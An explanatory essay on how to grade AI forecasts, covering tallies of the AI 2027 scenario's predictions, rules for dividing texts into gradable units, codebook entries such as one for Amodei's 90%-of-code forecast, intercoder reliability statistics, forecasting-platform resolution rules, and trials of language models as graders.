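Outside graders disagreed widely about the scenario's chapter on mid-2025. An early tracker reported "100% accuracy". *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* objected that the claims the tracker had settled were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario appeared, such as the claim that the better AI agents are expensive. The post instead graded the chapter's only two numerical predictions and found both behind schedule. One was a forecast of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, where the best score had reached 45%. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that every prediction timed for August had been "essentially realized" by the end of September.

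*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, covers the whole scenario. Its author, who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's authors, extracted 53 predictions. AI agents collect evidence on them, and the author approves each change of status. After about a year of tracking, the count was 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Those counts support several headlines:

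| What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are neither "emerging" nor untestable | 87% |

The tracker's author chose 51% and called it broadly in line with the 65% pace reported by the AI Futures Project. But the two percentages measure different things. If every prediction came true a month late, the pace would be close to 100%, but none would have been met on time. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's grading as a reference point, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

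According to the tracker, most capability predictions were behind schedule, while many about security and government were on time or early. The overall result therefore depends partly on how many predictions the grader splits each topic into. Splitting a paragraph about hacking into five claims rather than two would make the scenario look more accurate, even though the facts were the same.

A grader can also look for resemblances between a text and real events without dividing the text into separate predictions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) took this approach. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts. The update's writer found it hard to grade a story for accuracy because they couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they came. In one passage, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or fired in May 2027. The writer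 compared this with the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge later blocked. The political logic may be similar, but the scenario was about individuals inside an AI company and the real event concerned an entire company. Such comparisons can help readers think about where events are heading, but they can't produce a hit rate because nobody has counted the passages that don't resemble any real event.

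In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They had also changed the list of predictions. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, left out one about a Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and split their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into public and internal versions. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the rise from about 65% combines changes in AI with changes in the list, and only regrading the February list could separate the two.

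These percentages affect forecasts of when AI will automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% implied automation in mid-2027, while 60% implied early 2028.

By November, one measure had moved ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a METR estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If the estimate is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the same team had graded a closely related measure as behind. The new result is important evidence about what may happen next, but it is one unit, so it does not mean that the whole scenario is five months ahead.

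### Rules for dividing a text

Each prediction should have one subject, one measure and one date. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation by the end of 2026, making it one of the world's most valuable companies. That passage contains two predictions, one about revenue and one about valuation. The remark about the most valuable companies follows from the valuation, so it should not earn separate credit. The list of predictions should also specify whether the same company must meet both targets.

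Choosing a measure includes choosing whether to forecast a level or a change. After publishing the scenario, its authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's February post, one author said that there had been significant progress during 2025 and that the forecast's grade was arguably too harsh. A forecast of the increase might have done much better than the forecast of the level, which failed.

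Some claims can come true only if an earlier one does. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined four statements, the last three of which require the first. If the first fails, a grader who splits them records four misses, while a grader who groups them records one miss. If the forecaster got four of six other predictions right, splitting gives a score of 40% and grouping gives 57%. The simplest rule is to grade the first claim and grade the others only if it comes true.

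The AI Futures Project's February grading has a similar problem. Several passages describe a fictional model, Agent-1, and the project marked many of them correct by comparing them with real models. A reader pointed out that, according to the project's own graph, Agent-1 should be able to complete tasks that take a person between a week and a month, and no such model seemed to exist. If "Agent-1" means a model with that ability, the claims about its behaviour could not yet be graded, but if it means the leading model of late 2025, many of them were true.

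Explicit conditions need the same treatment. Since August 2026, the project's timeline forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, a milestone that arrives late should count neither for nor against the forecasts. The resolution criteria need to state how large a slowdown would void a forecast, or the forecasters could blame any miss on a minor slowdown.

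Other claims do not depend on each other logically but tend to come true together. A standard formula gives the number of independent units that a group of n related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their results. Seven compute predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 7/4, or 1.75, independent ones. This is a second reason for averaging by category, separate from the authors' view that compute was less central.

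Trivially true claims should stay on the list but out of the main score. The easiest to identify were already true on publication day. *AI 2027* says this was the case for its passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, and calls it an easy prediction. Obvious forecasts are harder to identify in hindsight. Kurzweil's readers argued at length over whether anyone in 1999 could have taken China's continued growth for granted. It is safer to ask people outside the project for probabilities when the forecast is published, and to leave out of the main score any claim that nearly all of them consider almost certain.

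LabDerIA's rules for a new ranking of AI-and-law forecasts include a test for triviality. Two people independently give each forecast one point each for a yes-or-no answer, a named actor, a date, a public source and real uncertainty, and a third person breaks ties. A forecast needs at least three points to be accepted. The rules should make real uncertainty compulsory, because a forecast that Google will publish its quarterly results by December would miss only that point and still be accepted with four.

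The team uses these points only to filter forecasts, arguing that weighting the Brier score by them would remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. A weight set in advance would not do this, because multiplying a forecaster's expected score by any fixed positive number doesn't change which probability is best to report. Weights can remove that incentive if they depend on the stated probability or if somebody chooses them after seeing the results.

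The list of predictions and their weights should therefore be final before anyone grades. If a prediction later proves impossible to grade, it should stay on the list, marked as ungradable, and any revised list should appear beside the original.

Two people should extract the units without seeing each other's lists or any verdicts. If the first finds n₁ units, the second finds n₂, and m match in subject, measure and date, their agreement is 2m / (n₁ + n₂). For example, if the lists have 53 and 41 units and 36 match, agreement is 72/94, or 0.77. Kappa does not work here because nobody can count the units that both people left out. Krippendorff has developed versions of alpha that compare where coders place the boundaries in a text.

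The two people should then agree on a final list, but it also helps to have graders apply the same rules to both original lists. If the hit rates are 50% and 53%, the division hardly matters, but if they are 40% and 57%, the forecaster's score depends heavily on who divided the text.

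## What does a codebook for an AI forecast contain, and how is it tested?

A codebook gives every grader the same definitions before anyone knows whether the forecast came true. Armstrong's instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* did this only in part, because they left each volunteer to define words like "many" and "routinely".

### The parts of an entry

In 1998, MacQueen, McLellan-Lemal and Kay set out a widely used codebook format for teams that code interviews and other texts. Each entry has a label, a short definition, a full definition, rules for when to use the code and when not to, and examples.

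The same parts work for a forecast. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. An entry has to choose one of them:

| Part | Code for interviews about tap water | Entry for a forecast about Waymo |
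|---|---|---|
| Label | Distrust | Waymo-London |
| Short definition | The speaker doubts that tap water is safe | Waymo carries paying passengers in London |
| Full definition | The speaker says or implies that tap water could harm someone's health | Waymo charges a member of the public for a trip within Greater London, with nobody in the driver's seat |
| When to use it | Include doubts about other people's homes | Include trips that only invited customers can book |
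| When not to use it | Exclude complaints about taste or price | Exclude announcements, permits and free test rides |
| Borderline example | "I buy bottled water for the children" counts only if the speaker gives health as the reason | A trip counts even if a remote worker helps the car past roadworks |

Many people will read only the short definition, like the reader who saw only the title of the question about AI songs, so it should cover the same cases as the full one. The borderline examples probably improve agreement the most, because graders would judge most clear cases the same way without help.

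Researchers often publish an agreement statistic without the rules their coders followed. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, examined 956 articles from four psychology journals and found 200 that used human coders. Of those 200, 79% reported an agreement statistic, but only 23% provided a sufficiently detailed coding manual. A missing manual would be a serious problem for forecasts, because the people who grade a ten-year forecast may never meet the people who wrote it.

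Conry-Murray and colleagues also point out that a rule such as "use this code as the default" can raise agreement while lowering validity. The equivalent rule for forecasts is "if in doubt, mark it false". Graders who follow it will agree more often, but they will also mark false the forecasts that came true and left little public evidence.

### What forecasts need in addition

Interview transcripts already exist when coding starts, but most evidence about a forecast appears later. A codebook entry for a forecast therefore has to specify what evidence graders should look for and what to do if they can't find it.

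A codebook should name the population, or group, that the forecast covers, such as one company's teams or all professional programmers. It also needs a measure, which is what graders count within that group, and a threshold that the measure must reach.

The deadline needs a time zone because many AI companies are in California. A model released in San Francisco at 5 p.m. on 31 December comes out on 1 January in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Among forecasting sites, Metaculus uses UTC unless a question says otherwise, while Good Judgment Open's FAQ sets Pacific Time as the default. A forecast that the model would appear before 1 January would be true on Good Judgment Open and false on Metaculus.

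The codebook should rank its sources in case they conflict. The author must also decide whether the forecast is about what a source reports or about what is actually the case, which Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks moderators to check. If METR publishes a time horizon of 40 hours and later corrects an error, lowering the figure to 30, a forecast that METR would report at least 35 hours came true, but a forecast that models would reach 35 hours did not.

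Graders use a fallback when a source becomes unavailable. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the human grader annulled three questions, all because data were unavailable. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the question's rules prohibit it. Finding an equivalent is harder for an AI benchmark because two programming tests can rank the same models differently. A safer fallback is to use the last archived copy of the leaderboard from the three months before the deadline, and to record a verdict of "cannot decide" if no such copy exists.

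Forecasts about what AI can do also need to state how much human help and computing power the AI may use. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, allowing several attempts in parallel raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. If a codebook entry doesn't limit the number of attempts, graders have to choose which of those scores to use.

### An entry for "AI writes 90% of the code"

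Someone could have written the entry below on 10 March 2025, the day of Amodei's forecast. It assumes he meant merged code at his own company and takes the later end of his "three to six months" as the deadline.

| Part | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Label | AI-90-Anthropic |
| Short definition | AI writes at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges in a month. |
| Full definition | In at least one full calendar month between the forecast and the deadline, language models write 90% or more of the lines that Anthropic adds or changes in merged code. Code is "merged" once it is in a shared repository from which colleagues can use it or the company can deploy it. |
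| Population | All of Anthropic's teams together |
| Measure | AI-written lines as a share of all lines added or changed. A line is AI-written if a language model produced its final text, ignoring spacing. |
| Threshold | 90% or more |
| Deadline | 10 September 2025, 23:59:59 UTC. August is the last full month that counts. |
| Include | Products, tests and internal tools, including tools that nobody would have built without AI |
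| Exclude | Scripts that nobody merges, code copied from outside the company, files that software other than a language model generates, and lines that someone only moves or reformats |
| Human help | People may plan the work, give instructions, and review or reject code. A line that a person edits counts as human-written. |
| Computing budget | No limit |
| Sources, in order | (1) A company-wide figure from Anthropic that explains how it counts. (2) An outside organisation's count from Anthropic's records. (3) An outside organisation's published estimate, but only if it is 80% or lower, or 95% or higher. |
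| Period and date of evidence | A count must cover an eligible month. An estimate may cover a period up to two months later. Graders ignore anything published after 10 September 2026. |
| Sources that count differently | Use the figure only if correcting for the difference could not move it across 90%. |
| Fallback | If no source qualifies, the verdict is "cannot decide". |
| Clear examples | True: Anthropic publishes a count of 96% for July. False: it publishes a count of 60% for August, its highest month. |
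| Borderline examples | An engineer renames a variable in 10 of 100 AI-written lines: 90 lines are AI-written. An executive says that "many teams" have reached 90%: this is not a company-wide figure, so ignore it. |

The limits of 80% and 95% allow for error in rough estimates. At the threshold, people write 10% of the lines. An estimate can settle the forecast only if it puts their share at 5% or less (half the threshold share) or at 20% or more (double it).

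Under this entry, the forecast was false. Redwood Research's estimate of about half the merged lines, published in October 2025, counts as an outside estimate and is well below 80%. Anthropic's later figure of just over 80% covers May 2026, so it cannot decide the grade, but it makes a share above 90% in August 2025 very unlikely.

The entry excludes most of the evidence behind the other verdicts. The Information and Futurism judged code in general, which is a different population from the one the entry covers. Amodei's remarks that the forecast had come true "on many teams" and "at some places" do not describe the whole company. The figures of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders covered scripts that nobody merged. Daring Fireball's anniversary verdict and the share prospectus describe periods after the deadline.

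Graders would also know how to handle Anthropic's counting method, which includes software-generated files in the total. The increase from 80% to 84% in the earlier example would still leave the share below 90%, so the verdict would not change.

None of this proves that Amodei meant merged code at Anthropic. A forecaster who meant something else could change a few lines of the entry:

| Intended meaning | Change to the entry | Verdict |
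|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | None | False |
| All code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Remove "merged" and the exclusion of scripts | Cannot decide |
| All professional software | Change the population and the sources | False |

The middle verdict is "cannot decide" because Redwood said only that the wider share was closer to 90% than to 50%, which does not clearly meet either limit. Publishing all three entries would be fairer than choosing one now, because the author already knows how each would turn out.

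### An entry for a named open problem

The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The codebook entry for a forecast that AI will settle this question could be shorter, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the answer, has published an exact statement of the problem.

| Part | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
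| Label | AI-P-NP |
| Definition | An AI system proves either that P = NP or that P ≠ NP, as the Clay Mathematics Institute defines them. |
| Deadline | The system's proof is public by 31 December 2027, 23:59:59 UTC. Checking may continue until 31 December 2028. |
| Human help | People may choose the problem, supply published papers, run software, and shorten or tidy the finished proof. They may not supply an unpublished idea or fill a gap. |
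| Computing budget | No limit |
| Evidence | The system's original output and a record of what people told it, plus either a proof that a proof checker accepts or publication in a refereed journal. For a computer-checked proof, two specialists must confirm that the formal statement matches the definition. |
| Exclude | Proofs that rely on an unproved conjecture, and proofs that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question |
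| Borderline examples | The system finds the decisive idea and people construct the proof: false. People publish only their simplified version of the system's proof: cannot decide. |

Under the same rules, the three graders would have disagreed less about the spanning-tree paper. All three would have needed to see the model's original output. If it contained a complete argument and the paper's authors had added no ideas of their own, each grader would have had to mark the forecast true, even one who preferred a stricter rule.

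The entry sets no limit on computing costs because companies often don't publish what a particular result cost. A limit of $1 million would pass the clairvoyance test but could leave real graders unable to decide. A limit makes more sense for a benchmark whose organisers record the cost of each attempt.

### Testing an entry before the outcome is known

Whoever writes an entry already knows what it is meant to say, so other people have to test whether the text conveys it. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (O'Connor and Joffe, 2020) reports that some researchers consider such tests inappropriate to the goals of qualitative analysis, though the tests can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. The objection is weaker for forecasts because a scored forecast needs one verdict, while a researcher may want to preserve several readings of an interview.

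Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists the conditions for a sound test. The coders work without communicating and use only the same written instructions. The cases cover the full variety of material the instructions are meant for, and other people with similar qualifications could replace the coders. Two coders may be too few if the people who will rely on the results differ widely.

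An unresolved forecast has no outcome yet, so graders need to test the codebook on substitutes, such as past cases. For example, they could apply the 90% entry to Google, with a threshold of 50% and a deadline at the end of 2025. This tests whether they can find the evidence and understand how a company counts.

Past cases rarely test every clause, so the author should also invent futures. Each one is a short account of what happened and what the sources published. For the 90% entry, they might include these:

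- Anthropic announces that AI wrote "about 90%" of merged lines in August.
- Anthropic buys a company in July whose engineers write everything by hand.
- Anthropic reports 93% for code written "with AI assistance" and does not define assistance.
- An AI agent reformats a million old lines, and the company's figure counts them as new.

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, describes several kinds of failure that can suggest further cases. In one, the outcome fits the question's wording but not its purpose. A forecast that a government will nationalise "an AI lab" could come true because the US government took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, and Ford had a research division for self-driving cars. In another, the outcome depends on something irrelevant. The answer to a question about when AI will master the game Angry Birds may depend on whether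 any well-funded team tries, rather than on how difficult the game is.

The forecaster should grade the invented futures too. This resembles member checking, in which qualitative researchers show their interpretations to the people they interviewed. If two graders agree with each other but not with the forecaster, the entry is reliable but does not capture what the forecaster meant. In March 2025, somebody could have asked Amodei whether 90% on a few teams and 50% across Anthropic would count as success.

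In *Coding Qualitative Data at Scale* (2022), Beresford, Wutich and colleagues describe a cycle for testing and revising a codebook, which their laboratory developed over 18 projects with 12 to 54 coders each. Project leaders draft a codebook in MacQueen's format. New coders then code a test set alone, usually about 25 pieces of text, and compare their codes with a lead coder's. The team discusses the disagreements and may revise the codebook. During the early rounds, the lead coder has no authority to declare their own codes correct. The lead coder then draws a new sample, and the cycle repeats until agreement is acceptable.

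Forecast graders can follow the same cycle, but the final test should use people who have seen only the text. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, distinguishes reliability within a team from reliability among people who did not help develop the codebook. A forecast needs the second kind because its eventual graders may be strangers to the project.

### A trial with numbers

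Suppose two graders test version 1.0 of the 90% entry on 10 ordinary cases and 20 borderline ones. They give the same verdict on 20 of the 30. Of the 10 disagreements, four are about figures that a company describes as "about 90%", three are about an acquisition, two are about "AI assistance", and one arises because a grader misread a date.

The author then writes version 1.1. It tells graders to take a published figure at face value and ignore "about". Code from an acquired company counts from the first full month after the purchase, and a figure for "assisted" code does not qualify unless the source says how much of it a model wrote. The misread date requires no change to the text. Two new graders then test version 1.1 on 30 fresh cases:

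| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on ordinary cases | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Same verdict on borderline cases | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Same verdict on all cases | 20 of 30 (67%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| 95% interval for that percentage | 49–81% | 70–95% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The alphas assume that each pair gave 30 "true" and 30 "false" verdicts. For version 1.1, the interval for percent agreement corresponds to an alpha between about 0.42 and 0.90. Under the customary thresholds, researchers would discard the data at the lower value and rely on them at the higher one.

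The trial does not firmly establish that the revision helped. If the revision had made no difference, a change this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The new graders may also have thought more alike than the old ones.

It would take about 180 cases to estimate agreement to within five percentage points. Adding graders would show whether other people read the entry the same way, but would not replace a wider range of cases. Rare problems are especially easy to miss. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their generated questions need annulment, but even after they checked 100, the interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. If 4% of possible futures made an entry ungradable, a random sample of 30 futures would contain none of them 29% of the time.

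Small trials are still worthwhile because their main use is to find faults. One disagreement about an acquisition is enough to show that the entry needs a rule for acquisitions. The statistic matters more when somebody wants to claim that the entry is ready.

### Why the trial figure is not the everyday figure

Two-thirds of the cases in the trial are borderline because the author deliberately chose cases that are hard to grade. Real outcomes are usually clearer. If 80% of real outcomes are ordinary, and graders agree as often as they did with version 1.1 (100% on ordinary cases and 80% on borderline ones), expected agreement is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% = 96%.

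That estimate is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how many outcomes will be borderline, and because agreement on 10 out of 10 ordinary cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70% on such cases. At that rate, expected agreement across all cases would be only 72%. It is best to report agreement on ordinary and borderline cases separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of how common borderline cases are.

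Alpha also tends to be lower when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The same graders can therefore get a higher alpha in a trial with equal numbers of true and false cases than on a list of mostly failed forecasts.

Easy cases can also inflate measured agreement. In simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55 when a quarter of the matches came from items that both coders marked as missing. An author could get the same effect by adding hypothetical futures in which Anthropic has closed and publishes nothing. Ordinary cases should resemble outcomes that people expect.

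Graders should record their independent verdicts before they discuss the cases. If the two graders agree on all 30 cases after talking, their agreement depends partly on what they told each other, not on the entry alone. One may have persuaded the other that an acquired company's code should count, although the entry doesn't mention acquisitions. Someone who reads only the entry would not know to count it. Krippendorff warns that settling uncertainties by consensus produces deceptively high agreement. Discussion can still help to improve an entry or reach a final verdict.

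For the same reason, Conry-Murray and colleagues advise against testing with cases used in training. They also recommend deciding in advance when practice will end and testing will begin, either on a set date or at a set standard, such as 90% agreement in two consecutive practice rounds. Otherwise a team can keep practising until it has a lucky round and then call that round the test.

Choosing the best pair of graders afterwards has a similar effect. With six simulated graders whose overall kappa was about 0.64, at least one pair reached 0.70 in 52% of simulations. A project should therefore report every test round and every grader who took part.

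### How forecasting platforms write questions

Forecasting platforms developed many of the same rules from experience. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, consider borderline cases, name fallback sources and give explicit dates. The question should also pass the clairvoyance test. The *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline should match the criteria. It also discourages questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as whether an AI company will "admit" that its model is dangerous, since a public figure under pressure may choose vaguer language.

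Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. That limit is only slightly longer than the grader in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed on average, so it leaves little room for complicated rules. Grading the 90% entry would probably exceed it, because graders have to find a figure and then learn how the company counted.

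Good Judgment Open has general rules for details that individual questions omit. Graders use the data as first released and ignore later revisions, though the site can review an obvious error, as it did when a United Nations agency overstated figures for Pakistan by a factor of one thousand. Graders do not round, so 1.011 is greater than 1.01. Lists of examples are not exhaustive unless the question says so. A codebook can put such rules on a common page instead of repeating them in every entry.

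Forecasting platforms and content analysts differ most over testing. On Metaculus, volunteer moderators review a question before it opens. This can catch unclear wording, but it does not measure how often people grading independently would reach the same verdict. Good Judgment Open generally declines to say how it would grade hypothetical scenarios, because it wants to consider all the details of an event before deciding, whereas a codebook author grades them and publishes the answers.

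Good Judgment Open's approach helps with events such as military operations, where the details are hard to foresee and narrow criteria could miss the main event. But forecasters then have to predict the site's judgment as well as the operation. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles with a procedure for deciding the details later. A codebook can do both by giving definite rules for the cases its author foresaw and naming someone to decide the rest.

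### Amending the rules after forecasts are in

Even a well-tested entry may have a gap that nobody notices until people have given their probabilities. Filling it then can be unfair to anyone who reasonably read the text another way. Metaculus therefore considers clarifications most appropriate when a question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when new detail fills a gap without substantially changing the meaning. In other cases, it may have to leave the question unscored.

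To judge whether an amendment changes the meaning, graders can apply the old and new texts to the same test cases without knowing which text is the amendment. An amendment that changes verdicts only on cases where the graders had disagreed is probably a clarification, but one that reverses verdicts they had agreed on has created a different question.

Adding a rule about acquisitions to the 90% entry would change the verdicts only on futures with an acquisition, where graders had disagreed. Replacing "merged lines" with "all lines" would reverse clear verdicts, such as the one on a future where the share is 60% of merged lines but 95% of all lines. The change to "all lines" therefore needs a new entry, and graders should keep using the old entry for existing forecasts.

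Even a clarification can hurt a forecaster who relied on the reading it rules out. The organisers should announce it to everyone, let forecasters update their probabilities, and keep the earlier probabilities with the text in force at the time. Metaculus' *Question Template* includes a log with the date, author and summary of each change.

*Guidelines*, the rules for a shared dictionary of AI forecasting terms, recommends that forecasters cite the version of the dictionary they used. A forecast that cites version 1.3 keeps that version's definitions even if version 2 changes them. Forecasters who depart from a standard definition mark the term with a caret (^). *Guidelines* also recommends archived links, so that graders can see what a web page contained at the time of the forecast.

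Amendments are riskiest when people already know, or think they know, what happened. On the prediction market Polymarket, users trade on the outcomes of events, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed results. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a dispute in which the company issued a clarification one hour before voting began, allowing voters to use information published after the market's deadline. The rule was reasonable, since evidence about an event often appears later, but many users objected to the company stepping in. The original criteria could have settled the issue before anyone had money at stake by setting a separate cutoff date for evidence.

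Sometimes a term is still undefined when the deadline arrives. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would "regularly sell" meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as regular selling or as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to define the terms. By then, any definition could favour one side. The ruling settled the bet, but the codebook should not list it as part of the original question. A later forecast can use the new definitions from the start.

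## Who should grade, and can language models do it?

Even a well-tested codebook leaves work for the grader, who has to find the evidence, apply the rules and deal with cases the author did not foresee. The possible graders differ in how much they know, how independently they work and what they stand to gain from a verdict:

| Grader | Knowledge | Independence | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
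| The forecaster | Knows what the forecast meant | None | Reputation, and sometimes money |
| Platform staff | Know the rules and past rulings, but often not the field | Usually one team giving one verdict | Little in any one question, though disputes cost the platform trust |
| Expert panel | Knows the field and its sources | High if members grade alone, low if they confer | Members may have made similar forecasts or work for a company involved |
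| Volunteers | Varies widely | High if they grade alone | Usually small, but people with strong views may be keener to take part |
| AI models | Broad, but patchy on recent events | Low between copies of one model, and limited between different models | The verdict may affect the model's maker |

Forecasters' knowledge is most useful before the outcome is known, when they can help the codebook's author define the terms. Afterwards, they have too much at stake to grade their own forecasts.

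Platform staff are quick and accountable, but traders have to trust one company. At Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events, an operations team checks each outcome against a source named in advance and refers ambiguous cases to a committee, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

Polymarket spreads the decision more widely. Somebody proposes an outcome with a deposit, and it stands unless someone challenges it. Traders dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, and holders of the UMA token vote on disputes that escalate. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, warn that a few large holders could sway such a vote. They describe a market with more than $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went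 to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The market had not defined "suit", so traders disagreed about whether he was wearing one, and many were furious when the token holders ruled that he was not.

A sensible minimum for a list of AI forecasts is two people who grade separately and have published no forecasts on the same questions. At least one should know how companies and benchmark organisers produce their figures.

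### Hiding the forecaster's name and confidence

Blinding means that graders see the claim but not who made it or how confident the forecaster was. Confidence matters because it determines how much an unfavorable verdict worsens the forecaster's score. If a claim is graded false, a forecaster who said 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90, while one who said 55% gets only 0.30. A sympathetic grader therefore has more reason to look for a generous reading of the 95% forecast.

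Blinding can also remove context that a grader needs. The reader who disputed Heinlein's forecast of space travel accepted the stricter interpretation only after seeing the passage that came before the forecast. One person should therefore read the whole source and write the codebook entry, and other people should grade from the entry alone.

Graders will recognise a forecast as famous as Amodei's, whatever the organisers remove. As a partial remedy, the organisers can give half the graders the opposite claim, that AI wrote less than 90% of Anthropic's merged code in every eligible month. If the graders are fair, the two groups should reach opposite verdicts. If most graders in each group mark their claim false, they are probably demanding too much evidence for whichever claim they see.

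### What several graders add

Fifteen people at the University of Melbourne with experience marking essays each scored the same 64 analytical reports on invented intelligence problems. They used a rubric based on Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the US government's standards for intelligence analysis. These standards include describing sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives.

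The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. Even though the graders had two hours of training, the correlation was only 0.366 for a single grader, which is conventionally "poor". Averaging the scores of three graders raised it to 0.61 ("good"), and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90 ("excellent").

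The graders were judging the quality of reasoning, not whether forecasts came true, so these figures don't show how many graders a forecast needs. But they closely follow a general rule, the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single grader has a reliability of 0.4, five graders have a combined reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77. For Melbourne's single-grader reliability of 0.366, the formula predicts 0.63 with three graders and 0.90 with fifteen.

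Improving the rules can help about as much as adding graders. One criterion in the Melbourne rubric, on the use of charts and other visual information, produced especially inconsistent scores. Dropping that criterion raised the reliability of three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, while doubling the number of graders to six would have raised reliability to 0.77.

The formula fails when all the graders share a misreading, because it counts everything they have in common as truth. Suppose that 30% of the variation in one grader's scores reflects the truth, 10% reflects a misreading that every grader shares, and 60% reflects the grader's own errors. The correlation between two graders is then 0.4. Averaging five graders reduces the variation from individual errors from 0.60 to 0.12, so reliability is 0.40/0.52 = 0.77, as before. But only 0.30/0.52, or 58%, of the variation in the average reflects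 the truth, and adding more graders could never raise that share above 75%.

Graders can also agree on the wrong verdict for a single forecast. If they all take "merged code" to include scripts that nobody merged, adding more graders won't correct the mistake.

### FutureSearch's test of AI graders

Additional graders cost little if they are language models. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web and separately grade their 1,499 generated questions. The copies disagreed on 131 questions. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those, and it overruled the majority on about a quarter of them.

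The expert who graded 100 questions by hand disagreed with the system on four. The expert would have changed one answer from true to false and another from false to true, and would have annulled the other two questions. The researchers estimated the error rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. With only one expert grading, some of the four disagreements could be the expert's mistakes.

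The system was weakest at recognising questions that nobody could grade. The Gemini copies annulled none, and all five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the questions on which the copies disagreed. The full set would have about 58 annulments at the researchers' estimated rate, and about 16 even at the bottom of their interval.

Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Gemini gave a verdict based on the current page because its "last updated" date fell in that period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. The Gemini copies also found no reports of additions to a US sanctions list and wrongly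 concluded that there had been none.

The copies with identical instructions disagreed least, so varying the instructions is a better way to find doubtful questions than repeating the same instructions.

Before anyone made a forecast, another agent checked every question for ambiguity. It had to check whether key terms were defined, whether dates included a year and time zone, and whether thresholds distinguished "at least 50%" from "more than 50%". It also had to consider whether a technicality could produce a verdict contrary to the spirit of the question, and to rate from 0 to 100 how well ten people looking at the question and its source would agree.

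This is a useful checklist for a codebook's author, but a model's guess about whether graders will agree can't replace testing whether they do. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which traders had later disputed, and asked them to predict which ones those were. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents that checked FutureSearch's questions may have done better, because they could search the web, while Wen and colleagues' models had only the rules and the dates.

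Bosse and colleagues consider their annulment rate better than Metaculus's rate of roughly 8%, but their interval includes 8%, so the true rates could be the same. Their questions also closed within about three months, so sources had less time to disappear than on Metaculus, where some questions run for years.

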